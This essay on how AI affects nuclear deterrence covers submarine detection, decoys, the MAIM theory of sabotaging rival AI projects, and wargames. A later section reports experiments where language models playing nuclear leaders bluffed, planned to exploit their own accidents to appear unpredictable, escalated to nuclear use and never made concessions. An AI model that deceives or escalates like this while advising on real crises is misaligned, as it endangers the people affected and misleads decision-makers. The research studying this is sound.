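The number of surviving warheads needed to deter an attack is partly a political question. Most academic theorists hold that even a few warheads would do so much damage that destroying 90 per cent of an enemy's arsenal would not be a victory. American policy has long aimed at "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes an optimistic school of thought, which holds that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly. A single warhead that is likely to survive might deter a cautious leader, but a leader who already expects nuclear war might see a strike that leaves only one warhead as the best option.

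### Searching the oceans

Submarines are harder to find than launchers because seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals, so navies rely mainly on sound. Stefanick (2025) explains in *Undersea nuclear forces* why better algorithms can only partly overcome these difficulties. Software searching a noisy ocean may have to decide millions of times an hour whether a faint sound is a submarine. If it makes a million decisions an hour and wrongly reports a submarine in one of every 10,000, it produces 100 false alarms an hour. Making the software less sensitive reduces false alarms but causes it to miss quieter submarines.

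The size of the search area is just as important. American missile submarines can use tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. An underwater drone that travels at 20 kilometres an hour and can hear a submarine up to 10 kilometres away on either side would search 400 square kilometres an hour, so 100 drones would take about three weeks to cover 20 million square kilometres once. Even then they could miss a submarine that had moved into water they had already searched. Under a standard formula for random search, the chance of detection is 1 − *e*^(−*s*), where *s* is the total area searched, counting repeats, divided by the area of the whole zone. The chance is therefore 63 per cent after three weeks and 95 per cent after nine.

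The assumed detection range of 10 kilometres may be far too long. In 2009, a British and a French missile submarine were so quiet that they collided in the Atlantic. If the drones could detect submarines only within 1 kilometre on either side, they would need about 30 weeks to cover the area once.

A drone that finds a submarine then has to identify it and report it. Finabel (2026), a European military organisation, notes that passive sonar, which only listens, cannot reliably distinguish missile submarines from non-nuclear ones. Active sonar sends out pulses of sound, which submarines can usually detect from much further away than the sonar can detect them. Horowitz points out that small underwater vehicles have limited power and that communicating underwater is difficult, which makes it hard to track submarines in real time.

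The problem is very different for China and Russia. Coté (2019) writes that how easily a submarine can hide depends on whose it is, who is hunting it and where. Chinese and Russian missile submarines usually stay fairly close to home, because American submarines might detect them as they leave port. The same 100 drones would need only about a day to cover a zone of 1 million square kilometres once. But Chinese or Russian aircraft, ships, mines and submarines defend these waters. Stefanick argues that new sensors will help these defenders more than distant searchers, because sensors are easier to install and maintain near home. In a conventional war, a drone network meant only to hunt attack submarines could also threaten missile submarines by accident.

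Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and concluded that a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to emerge in the coming decades. Sanchez found that only AI applied to passive sonar could improve detection, and only gradually. *Transparent Oceans?* (2020) suggested that navies might be unable to keep their submarines hidden by the 2050s. The more recent assessments are better evidence about known technologies, though none of these studies is much of a guide to sensors that nobody has invented yet.

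### Decoys and deception

AI also helps the side that is hiding its forces. Fetter and Sankaran (2024) observe in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* that the technologies used for tracking could also offer new ways to deceive an enemy and make communications and warning more robust. The RAND researcher Edward Geist argues that AI could improve states' deception enough to offset advances in surveillance. He also suggests that some problems of finding hidden forces may be impossible to compute in practice, even for extremely advanced AI. Winter-Levy described this second argument to 80,000 Hours but was not sure he would go that far.

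Suppose a country hides 100 launchers among 300 decoys. The attacker's software identifies 90 per cent of the real launchers and misidentifies 10 per cent of the decoys as launchers. The resulting list has 120 targets but omits 10 real launchers, which would survive even if every warhead destroyed its target. The attacker could adjust the software to identify 99 per cent of the real launchers, but if it then misidentified half the decoys, the list would grow to 249 targets and still omit one real launcher.

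The defender can test decoys with its own AI and keep only the designs that fool it. It can also hide launchers under bridges and netting, or play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. These measures are cheap compared with a global tracking network, but they have to fool several kinds of sensor at once, and the defender cannot be sure which ones the attacker has. A decoy truck that looks real from above but never leaves its shed may fool a satellite for a day and an analyst for much less time.

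An attacker cannot rehearse a splendid first strike, which gives deception an advantage that detection rates don't capture. As Lalwani put it, a president told that software had located all of China's nuclear weapons would have to decide whether to believe it. To be certain, the president would have to know that no countermeasure had worked, including unknown ones.

### If one country gets far ahead

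Most of these replies assume that the defender has time to respond. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) argues that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to about a tenth of today's level. The leading country could then quickly build the sensors, weapons and defences for a counterforce strike, while a rival with weaker AI struggled to keep up. Pimpale's version of the plan includes thousands of ground-based interceptors and about 100,000 in space. It also exploits Russia and China's practice of keeping their mobile launchers in garrison in peacetime, which means a surprise attacker would not have to track them.

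AI advances that threaten retaliatory forces would be worrying because military procurement is slow. The United States began building its first *Columbia*-class missile submarine in 2020 and expected to finish it in 2031, and even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025). But defenders can respond in months with decoys, netting and more frequent movement. They would also notice a rival launching 100,000 interceptors. Winter-Levy is more concerned about software that extracts more information from data a country already collects, because its rivals might not know that anything had changed.

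The forum post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* considers very advanced AI and concludes that a large technological lead could make a disarming strike possible, but not certain enough to justify the risk. Armed forces also need time to test new systems and change their plans, however quickly the software improves. Together, these points make a deliberate disarming strike unlikely in the near future, but they are much less reassuring about how a state that feels exposed will behave.

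### When fear of vulnerability is enough

*Against racing to AGI* (2025), citing Geist and his RAND colleague Andrew Lohn, warns that merely appearing able to find a rival's nuclear forces might undermine deterrence. An attacker has to be nearly certain of destroying all of those forces before a strike makes sense, but a defender who doesn't know about the attacker's doubts may start taking precautions on suspicion alone.

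Suppose American software can find only 60 per cent of a rival's launchers, and American leaders know this. If the rival's leaders believe it can find 99 per cent, they may expect only one launcher in a hundred to survive an American strike. They will then act as though their forces are vulnerable, and in the earlier game the threshold for striking first was much lower when forces were vulnerable. American boasts about AI would make this worse, and silence might too. To convince the rival that its forces are safer than it thinks, the United States would have to reveal what its software can and cannot do, which would also help the rival hide its launchers.

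The rival's precautions could be dangerous even if they work. Winter-Levy gives several examples. Launchers that drive faster have more accidents. Forces that communicate less are harder to locate but also harder to control. Delegating launch authority carries the risk of misuse described earlier. Building more warheads and decoys costs money and increases mutual suspicion. Moving launchers out of garrison in a crisis protects them, but it would give an adversary considering an attack a reason to strike before they leave.

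The same fear could lead states to use AI in riskier ways. Horowitz expects states to take fewer chances with AI when they trust their second-strike forces. An insecure government might want automated warning or uncrewed nuclear weapons even if they were less reliable. Horowitz suggests North Korea and perhaps Pakistan could find automation more tempting than countries with secure forces would. He also thinks Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear submarines and bombers fits this pattern, while senior American officials, who have more confidence in their forces, have sounded unenthusiastic about using AI for core nuclear tasks.

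The claim is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Russia might want such weapons because its conventional forces are weaker than America's, as Horowitz mentions, or because the weapons are useful for intimidating people. An insecure government might also decide that an unreliable system is too risky and buy more launchers instead. Horowitz calls this an empirical question that the coming years will help to answer. If he is right, however, surveillance software could increase nuclear risk even if it never finds a submarine, by leading the submarine's owner to automate something else.

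### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A state that expects a rival's AI to expose its nuclear forces in a few years has a motive for preventive attack, and it might attack the AI project instead of the rival's weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) builds a theory of deterrence around this possibility. The theory is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with Cold War mutual assured destruction.

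The argument starts with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. If a state tried to build it and lost control, everyone would be in danger. If the state kept control, it might gain weapons that let it dominate other states, perhaps by exposing their submarines or stopping their missiles. Rivals would fear either outcome, so they would threaten to sabotage the project. They could secretly degrade its training runs through cyber attacks or, at the extreme, bomb its data centres. Knowing this, no state would openly seek dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), and they consider sabotage easy enough that the leading AI powers are already in it.

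They cite two Cold War precedents for the fear behind it: the philosopher Bertrand Russell's proposal for preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and American deliberations in the early 1960s about crippling China's nuclear programme. The United States carried out neither attack. Countries have sabotaged nuclear programmes. The Stuxnet computer virus, for example, had damaged Iran's centrifuges by 2010, but Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to respond. Stuxnet also did not end Iran's programme, and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear facilities in 2025.

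A simple calculation shows when a preventive attack might look worthwhile. Suppose a government sees a 30 per cent chance that a rival's project will lead to domination, which it counts as a loss of 100 points. The expected loss from doing nothing is 30 points. Sabotage would reduce the chance of domination to 10 per cent but carries a 15 per cent risk of a war, also counted as a loss of 100 points. Its expected loss is 15 + 0.85 × 10, or 23.5 points, so sabotage looks better. If the government counted domination as a loss of only 50 points, and war still as 100, the expected loss would be 15 points from doing nothing and about 19 from sabotage, so it should wait.

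Winter-Levy and Lalwani give reasons to think the smaller figure may be more accurate. The United States had overwhelming technological superiority over North Vietnam and the Taliban and lost to both. It did not use its early nuclear monopoly to impose its will on the Soviet Union. The United States and South Korea together have an economy about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet they cannot force it to give way on matters it considers vital. These examples are much weaker evidence about an AI that could disarm a nuclear rival, the case that most worries Hendrycks and colleagues.

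MAIM also needs a red line that both sides can recognise. Unlike a nuclear explosion, a "destabilizing" AI project may look much like a commercial one until late in its development. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a rival is making a bid for dominance, and that spies would detect a real bid 80 per cent of the time but would also report a bid 10 per cent of the time when there was none. If they report a bid, there is only a 47 per cent chance that it is real. A state that may be sabotaged even if it shows restraint has little reason to show any.

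Hendrycks and colleagues propose clearly communicated escalation ladders, which would set out which responses follow which actions, and more transparency into data centres. These measures would help, and inspectors could observe large data centres more easily than they could judge whether an officer watching a radar screen would wait before acting. But they could not tell from the number of chips what a project is trying to build or how close it is. Hendrycks and colleagues list defining thresholds, signalling intent and watching rival projects among the strategy's "wicked problems", which have no clear technical solution.

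MAIM's threats are more believable than a threat to destroy a country over an AI project, because sabotage can vary in scale and a state can start small. But if the sabotage is small and secret, the rival may mistake it for an ordinary fault and learn nothing from it. Bombing a data centre sends a clear message, but it is an attack on the territory of a nuclear power. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI infrastructure built far from cities, which would save lives in such an attack. It would also make the attack easier to order, which strengthens the threat but could make war more likely.

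The biggest difference between MAIM and nuclear deterrence is in what each requires to be stable. Mutual assured destruction is most stable when both sides can protect their weapons, whereas MAIM works only while both sides' AI projects remain easy to sabotage. Each state therefore has a reason to bury its data centres, spread work among several sites and keep backup copies of its models. If sabotage delays a project by two weeks instead of a year, the threat deters far less. A rival that sees these protections being built may decide to attack before they are finished, as in other preventive wars.

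MAIM's supporters can fairly answer that governments will consider sabotage whether or not anyone has a theory about it. An uncertain threat can deter, as Schelling argued, and agreeing on warnings and limits in advance is better than improvising them when a rival seems about to succeed. This is a good argument for discussing red lines, but a weaker one for relying on sabotage to enforce them. Secure nuclear forces make the problem less urgent, because a country that can still retaliate has less reason to fear a rival's AI. They also make sabotage more dangerous, because the country whose data centres are attacked can retaliate too.

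## What do experiments with people and AI models show?

Leaders who wrongly believe their nuclear forces are vulnerable may act as dangerously as leaders whose forces really are. AI's effect on deterrence therefore depends partly on how people respond to fast machines and to a computer's advice. Researchers can't stage a nuclear crisis to study this, so they have run wargames with experts, surveyed the public and made AI models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers.

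### Experts in wargames

RAND published an early wargame in 2020 about a conventional conflict involving both people and autonomous systems. Players could choose how much freedom to give their machines, and they used those settings to show resolve, much as Schelling's driver presses the accelerator. The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation.

Before the game, the researchers had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring much. As the game went on, the fighting grew until it killed people. Yuna Wong, the lead author, recalled in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the first deaths "really raised the temperature". She also said the machines had escalated in ways the players did not expect and could not manage. RAND concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones. The reaction to the deaths suggests that this is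 because anyone who attacks a crewed ship has to expect a much angrier response.

This was one exploratory game, and its designers and players had to imagine how future machines would behave. It shows how experienced people imagine machine speed could lead to unwanted escalation, but not how likely that is to happen in a real conflict.

In early 2023, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research organisation, ran a more controlled experiment. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two games with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. They made decisions for the fictional Green State, which had a nuclear-armed rival, Purple State, and a treaty ally, Orange State. The researchers randomly split the players into two groups with almost identical briefings. One group received an intelligence estimate of how far Purple had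 built AI into its armed forces and government. The other knew that Purple had military AI but not how Purple used it.

The players did not know that the researchers had scripted Purple to escalate in every round. The first round was a crisis over a maritime dispute. In the second, Purple fired cruise missiles at Orange's bases and killed four Green advisers. In the third, it struck Green's early-warning radars and intelligence satellites with conventional weapons and threatened to use nuclear weapons.

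The two groups did not differ significantly in their overall strategy or in how likely they thought nuclear escalation was. Most players combined diplomacy with other kinds of pressure. Many also wanted more surveillance of Purple, although some worried that Purple's warning software might mistake the extra activity for preparation for war. The groups differed significantly only in the third round, when the one that knew less about Purple's AI hit back harder with conventional weapons, arguing that a decisive blow would prevent something worse. The better-informed group chose limited strikes and tried to leave Purple a way out.

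CSIS concluded that AI "does not pose risks on its own", which is more than the experiment can support. Both groups faced a rival that used AI, so the games compared known AI with unknown AI and never tested a crisis without it. CSIS suggests adding a group without AI in future. The sample was also too small to rule out large effects. If secrecy about Purple's AI doubled the share of players choosing a risky response, from 30 to 60 per cent, a standard statistical test with about 15 players in each group would miss that difference more than half the time.

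The third-round result is more useful, even with so few players, because it came from random assignment and has a plausible explanation. Players who could not judge how Purple's software would respond tried to compensate with force. Some also feared that attacking Purple's communications would deprive its software of new data, which might lead it to give Purple's leaders even worse advice. In a real crisis, a government would nearly always be in the less informed group's position, since states closely guard the details of their military AI.

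### Advice and threats from machines

A large sample makes it easier to test whether people would defer to a machine. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or an adversary's. They then saw a recommendation, supposedly from a human analyst or an AI system, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in training.

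Participants changed 23 per cent of their answers after receiving advice. The advice was wrong about as often as it was right, so it would have contradicted the first answer roughly half the time. If participants switched only when the adviser disagreed with them, they switched in nearly half of those cases. They followed a well-tested human slightly more readily than a well-tested AI, but preferred the AI when both were still in training.

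Unexpectedly, people with a modest background in AI were the most likely to change their answers when the adviser was an AI. They did so 25 per cent of the time, compared with about 20 per cent for people with almost no background and 16 per cent for those with the most. A little familiarity with AI seems to make people overconfident, which resembles the early period of overtrust in Horowitz's later model. The figure for the most knowledgeable people is uncertain because there were few of them; only 25 participants answered both factual questions about AI fully correctly.

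Changing an answer is also not necessarily a sign of automation bias, because participants who were close to guessing had good reason to listen to a well-tested system. In five practice rounds, they identified an average of 2.65 aircraft correctly, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing. The experiment therefore measures how much people rely on advice better than it measures whether they rely on it too much. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a fair stand-in for the junior personnel who would do this work. That is reasonable for basic psychology, but a trained radar officer would start with more skill and would usually have other sensors to check.

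People may also respond differently to a threat when a machine would carry it out. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports that survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) found that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they reduce human control. This fits Schelling's theory, since a machine will carry out retaliation that a president might shrink from.

Greater credibility alone would not make automation worthwhile. Suppose that the defender would lose 10 points if it lost a disputed territory and 100 if it launched by mistake. For every percentage point that automation adds to the chance of a mistaken launch, it must cut the chance of an attack by more than ten percentage points. The required cut is even larger because, if the rival attacks anyway, the machine increases the defender's loss from 10 points to 100. A rival's leaders might also suspect a hidden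 off switch, and survey participants are a poor guide to what those leaders would believe.

### Three AI models in a nuclear crisis

Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, replaced the human players with three large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The models played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

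On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intended action and privately chose its actual one, so it could bluff. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options, described in words, that ran from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

Payne also built in accidents. Whenever a model chose an option at the level of nuclear signalling or above, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the program would replace it with one that was one to three steps more extreme. Only the model whose choice had been replaced was told that this was an accident. At a 10 per cent risk per turn, a model that stayed at or above the nuclear signalling level for ten turns would have a 65 per cent chance of at least one accident. Accidents happened in 86 per cent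 of the games.

Both sides made nuclear signals, such as putting weapons on alert, in 95 per cent of games, and at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in the same share. The figure counts games in which this happened at least once, not the share of decisions, although AI Frontiers and a number of headlines reported that the models reached for nuclear weapons 95 per cent of the time. Tactical strikes on military targets were far more common than attacks on cities.

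| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Reached full nuclear war | Never | Twice, by accident | Once, by choice |

The wins leave out the games that models played against themselves. The percentages include them and count both sides.

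GPT-5.2 behaved very differently depending on whether a game had a deadline. Without one, it was cautious, and its opponents learned that they could safely push it. It used a tactical nuclear weapon in only one of six games without a deadline, but in all eight games with one. It twice reached full nuclear war, both times because the accident rule turned a more limited action into attacks on cities. In one case it had chosen a final nuclear warning, and in the other a campaign of tactical strikes that it described as strictly limited to military targets. Only Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war.

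Gemini made that choice to launch on the fourth turn of a scenario about the fear of a first strike. Payne had written in the briefing that the enemy was about to attack and that whichever side struck first would probably survive. This resembles the game with vulnerable forces, with the briefing supplying a high estimate of *p* in advance. Claude received the same kind of briefing in a game against Gemini and opened by returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions. It reasoned that the intelligence had significant gaps and that acting on it could start the war it feared, and it went on to win the game.

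The models issued 285 explicit conditional threats, most of which failed. The opponent de-escalated on the next turn after only 27 per cent of the threats. When the stakes were low, Claude usually did what it announced, but when they were higher it often went further. The models also saw ways to benefit from their own accidents. After one, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its opponent might now think it unpredictable and that it could exploit this. A hotline would help little if one side preferred to keep the other confused.

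The models never made a concession in about 650 choices, although eight of the 30 options involved giving something up, from a symbolic gesture to surrender. Their mildest choice was to return their forces to where they had started, which they did 6.9 per cent of the time. If AI advisers shared this habit, it would be a serious flaw, because in Powell's argument the option of backing down keeps a crisis stable. A leader whose software never listed a concession might overlook the best move available.

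### What the game rewarded

Some of this behaviour came from the rules. The side that took the more extreme action on a given turn generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that made a concession while its opponent did not would lose territory. The scenarios also discouraged retreat. In one, allies would defect if the player backed down, and in another, the regime would be destroyed if it lost. The winner also did not have to govern a country damaged by nuclear war, because the game was over.

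The rules don't fully explain the models' behaviour, because models responded to them differently. In a scenario about the credibility of alliances, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, even though one side was slowly losing territory. Claude and Gemini threatened nuclear strikes on cities within 16 turns of the same scenario. Payne suspects that training from human feedback, in which developers reward answers that people rate highly, made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate until defeat seemed certain. He accepts that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this.

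Payne also acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions, and that the games with deadlines used different scenarios from those without. The games without deadlines were about alliances and shifts of power, while those with deadlines were about scarce minerals, a feared first strike, the survival of a regime and a military standoff. GPT-5.2's change from one in six to eight in eight is too large to dismiss as luck, but the different scenarios may have caused some of it. Payne thinks the deadlines are the better explanation because each model behaved fairly consistently across scenarios. Running each scenario both with and without a deadline would show how much of the change the deadlines caused.

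### Asking the same question again

Two studies from August 2026 used single decisions instead of long games, which lets researchers change one thing at a time. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios for *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. About half were on escalation and the rest on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They varied which country the model was advising and, in the escalation scenarios, sometimes added sentences about a threat to that country's survival. Eight American and Chinese models answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 responses.

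In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats. Nuclear use made up less than 2 per cent of each model's answers, and Claude never chose it.

Part of the gap between these figures and Payne's 95 per cent comes from the number of choices in each of his games. The games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two players made about 31 choices between them. If each choice carried a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games would include at least one nuclear strike. The rest of the gap probably arises because each side was responding to losses and earlier escalation, and because the games rewarded going further than the opponent.

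In the benchmark, GPT-5.2's behaviour seems to have depended more on being behind in a game that was about to end than on dramatic wording. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was in danger and raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike, the share of GPT-5.2's answers that involved nuclear threats or use rose by only about 4 percentage points.

The most worrying result for anyone planning to use such a model as an adviser is its inconsistency. The model gave the same answer all five times on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. On 24 per cent, it recommended a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. The researchers shuffled the order of the options each time but did not change the content of the question.

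Models' answers also varied with the country they were advising. They chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. This difference may reflect the states' different doctrines, which models often mentioned, rather than bias. But an analyst who used a model to predict North Korean behaviour might rate the danger higher than the evidence justifies. Jensen and colleagues have no correct answers or human answers to compare with the models' answers, so they cannot say which differences are mistakes.

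Even the language of a model's reasoning can change its answer. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to choose the final move in a contest over an invented resource. Only the model's side had nuclear weapons, so a launch guaranteed victory with no risk of retaliation. In one version, the model's side was already certain to win, so a launch was pointless.

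In that version, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese one. When the English prompt also told it to do all its analysis in English, it launched in 93 per cent of runs, compared with 37 per cent when it was told to reason in Japanese. When the model reasoned in Japanese, it often brought up the morality of killing millions of people, which the prompt had not mentioned. French had the same restraining effect on Sonnet but raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's launch rate from 53 to 100 per cent. Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched most of the time in every language.

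Touchent's scenario tests something closer to the nuclear taboo, the moral norm against using nuclear weapons at all. It does not test deterrence, because the rival could not strike back. It also shows that a single test can establish little about a model. All three of these studies included GPT-5.2.

| Situation | How often GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| Long game against a nuclear-armed rival, no deadline | 1 of 6 appearances |
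| Game against a nuclear-armed rival, with a deadline | 8 of 8 appearances |
| Single recommendation to a nuclear-armed state | Under 2% of answers |
| Single move against a rival that cannot retaliate | 93–100% of runs |

The model's behaviour depended heavily on what the exercise rewarded and what the other side could do. Someone could therefore call it cautious based on the first and third rows, or reckless based on the second and fourth. To learn how the model would behave in its own planning system, a military would have to test it there, with the documents and instructions the model would receive in use.

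Two studies from 2024 had already found worrying behaviour in older models. As Jensen and colleagues describe them, Rivera and colleagues found that most models escalated in wargames between invented countries, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a wargame between the United States and China. The game had no nuclear options, but the models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts'. These results no longer describe current AI. Lamparth's comparison with people is still useful, because without one it is hard to know whether a model is unusually aggressive or the scenario would make anyone escalate.

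### Speed or desperation?

The argument that AI undermines deterrence relies heavily on speed, but few of these experiments test its effect. RAND's players saw fast machines cause escalation, but one exploratory game cannot show how much slower machines would have helped. CSIS's players discussed their moves in rounds and never had to keep up with a machine. The harder rounds of the aircraft experiment gave people less time and more heavily obscured pictures. People changed their answers about 3 percentage points more often in those rounds, but Horowitz and Kahn cannot separate the effect of hurrying from that of seeing less.

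Payne's deadlines limited the number of turns, not the time a model had to think, so they don't show how speed affects decisions. A model went through the same stages of reasoning on the last turn of a 12-turn game as on the twelfth turn of a 40-turn game. But on the last turn of the shorter game, a player who was behind had no later chance to recover, so waiting meant certain defeat.

This resembles Ellsberg's point that a state may strike because peace has become worth less to it. GPT-5.2's behaviour fits this logic better than the idea that haste causes mistakes. Speed could still lead to such a strike indirectly, if fast conventional fighting left a government facing defeat within hours instead of months. The remedy would then be to give the losing side a tolerable way out, and a few more minutes of warning would do little good.

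A direct test of speed would be to give experienced people the same crisis and information, but randomly allow some 5 minutes to decide and others 30. Half of each group could have an AI adviser. This would show whether people make worse decisions when rushed, and whether the AI helps or adds to the problem. The stakes would still be imaginary, but the comparison would isolate the effect of time pressure.

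### When a person makes the decision

In a real crisis, a person would decide and a model would at most advise. AI Frontiers argues that political leaders would not follow an AI's advice against their own judgement, and points out that only 3 per cent of Americans think people should trust information from AI at least almost all of the time. This is a good reason not to treat Payne's games as forecasts of nuclear war. But a model could help staff write the intelligence summary or draw up the list of options, and the leader might never know which judgements had come from software.

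Combining the results for models and people gives only a rough guess at how often a model's advice would push people towards a nuclear option. If a model recommends one 23 per cent of the time, and people change their minds on an AI's advice 25 per cent of the time, the combined figure is about 6 per cent of decisions. But the 25 per cent comes from members of the public identifying aircraft in a few seconds, and Horowitz and Kahn note earlier research suggesting that people become more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rise. Advisers would also argue with one another, and some would object to a recommendation they thought was irrational. Jensen and colleagues call for studies of people and models working together, which would measure the effect directly.

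The missing stakes affect people and models differently. Payne suggests that fear helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, and that models can reason about nuclear war without feeling any. Wargame players know they will go home afterwards, so they probably feel less fear than a president would. Fear can also make people act rashly, so its absence does not necessarily make a game more violent than reality.

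Models may also respond to the artificial setting. Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game because several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. A model that treats a launch as a winning move in a game might refuse to recommend one in a real crisis. It might also fail to recognise a real crisis if a military described it in the dry language of a planning exercise.

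Inconsistent answers could cause trouble even if no leader defers to a machine. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in 20 per cent of its answers to a question. An official who already favours a threat can ask the question five times and has about a 67 per cent chance of getting at least one answer that recommends it. The official can then show colleagues only that answer. To guard against this, a government would have to keep a record of every question and answer, and show decision-makers how often the model's answers had differed.

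## Can collective security replace deterrence?

Under deterrence, each government judges a crisis for itself, using advice from its staff and software. Collective security would hand part of that judgement, and the job of punishing an attacker, to a large group of states. In *Collective Security*, Stromberg dates the idea to 1914 and the name to the 1930s. The League of Nations Covenant of 1919 and the UN Charter of 1945 both adopted the idea in an imperfect form.

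### From rule to enforcement

The members of a collective security system first agree on a rule, normally that no state may use force to take territory or overturn a government. If fighting breaks out, they work out who broke the rule. They then jointly choose and carry out a response, such as cutting off trade or sending troops.

Under the Covenant, League members promised to protect one another's territory and independence. If a member went to war in breach of its promises, the others were to treat this as an attack on all of them and stop trading with it at once. The League's Council could only recommend military action, and most of its decisions had to be unanimous. The League also lacked some of the strongest states. In *Diplomacy*, Kissinger (1994) notes that Europe set out to preserve stability through collective security without the United States, whose president had inspired the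 plan.

The UN Charter gave more power to a smaller body, the Security Council, which now has 15 members. The Council decides whether a state has committed aggression, and it can order sanctions or authorise war. A decision needs nine votes, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) can veto it. All five have nuclear weapons. The Charter's drafters expected countries to make troops available to the Council under special agreements, but no country has signed one.

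The veto has a sensible purpose, because a vote to fight one of the five permanent members could commit the UN to a world war. But it also prevents the Council from acting against the states most able to start a nuclear war. In February 2022, 11 of the 15 members supported a resolution deploring Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and Russia vetoed it.

### From Manchuria to Kuwait

On 18 September 1931, Japanese officers blew up a short stretch of Japanese-owned railway in Manchuria, blamed Chinese soldiers and used the explosion as an excuse to invade. China appealed to the League of Nations within days. The League sent a commission, but it didn't reach Manchuria until the following April, after Japan had set up a puppet state there. When the League adopted the commission's findings in February 1933, Japan walked out, and nobody imposed sanctions.

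The League was much quicker to blame Italy for invading Ethiopia in 1935, but its members did not want to make the sacrifices a strong response required. Their sanctions left out oil, and Britain kept the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships. Britain and France still hoped Italy would help them against Germany. Italian troops took the Ethiopian capital seven months after the invasion began.

In June 1950 the Security Council blamed North Korea for invading the South on the day of the invasion. Two Australian officers had just finished inspecting the border for the UN and had reported that the South's army was set up only for defence. The Soviet Union could not veto the response because it was boycotting the Council over who should represent China. Sixteen countries eventually sent combat forces, most of them American. After the Soviet delegate returned in August, the Council could do little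 more. Soviet pilots secretly fought American aircraft over Korea, and Washington kept their involvement quiet to avoid a wider war.

| Attack | Time taken to blame a state | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Manchuria, 1931 | 17 months | No sanctions |
| Ethiopia, 1935 | 4 days | Limited sanctions after about six weeks |
| Korea, 1950 | Same day | Call for military help two days later |
| Kuwait, 1990 | Same day | Sanctions within a week; war after months |

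In the last three cases, an army had openly crossed a border. In Manchuria the attacker had faked the evidence, and the League took well over a year to reach a verdict.

### The case for an overwhelming coalition

The political scientists Charles and Clifford Kupchan made one of the best-known modern cases for collective security in 1991. Under collective security, an aggressor faces nearly every other state, whereas in an ordinary balance of power it faces only those that feel threatened and may hope to defeat them. States that trust the system can also buy fewer offensive weapons, which eases the security dilemma. However, the Kupchans saw serious flaws in the ideal version and recommended that Europe adopt a concert, in which a few major powers consult one another and coordinate their policies.

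More recent supporters point to Ukraine. *A call for a security order in Europe based on collective security* (2022) argues that the West failed to include Russia as an equal after 1989 and expanded NATO instead, which kept the old balance-of-power contest going until it led to war. Toda Peace Institute's *The Case for Collective Security in Europe After the War in Ukraine* puts the number of soldiers killed or wounded in that war at more than one and a half million, which is a good reason to look for something better. But nobody can know whether a system that included Russia would have prevented the invasion. Russia invaded even though it had already accepted the UN Charter's rule against conquest.

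### Disputed blame and free-riding

In *The False Promise of International Institutions*, Mearsheimer (1994) responded to the revival of interest in collective security after the Cold War. He thought the theory relied on trust without explaining how states that fear one another would come to trust one another. A state that gives up its alliances and relies on the group is in serious danger if the group does not come to its defense.

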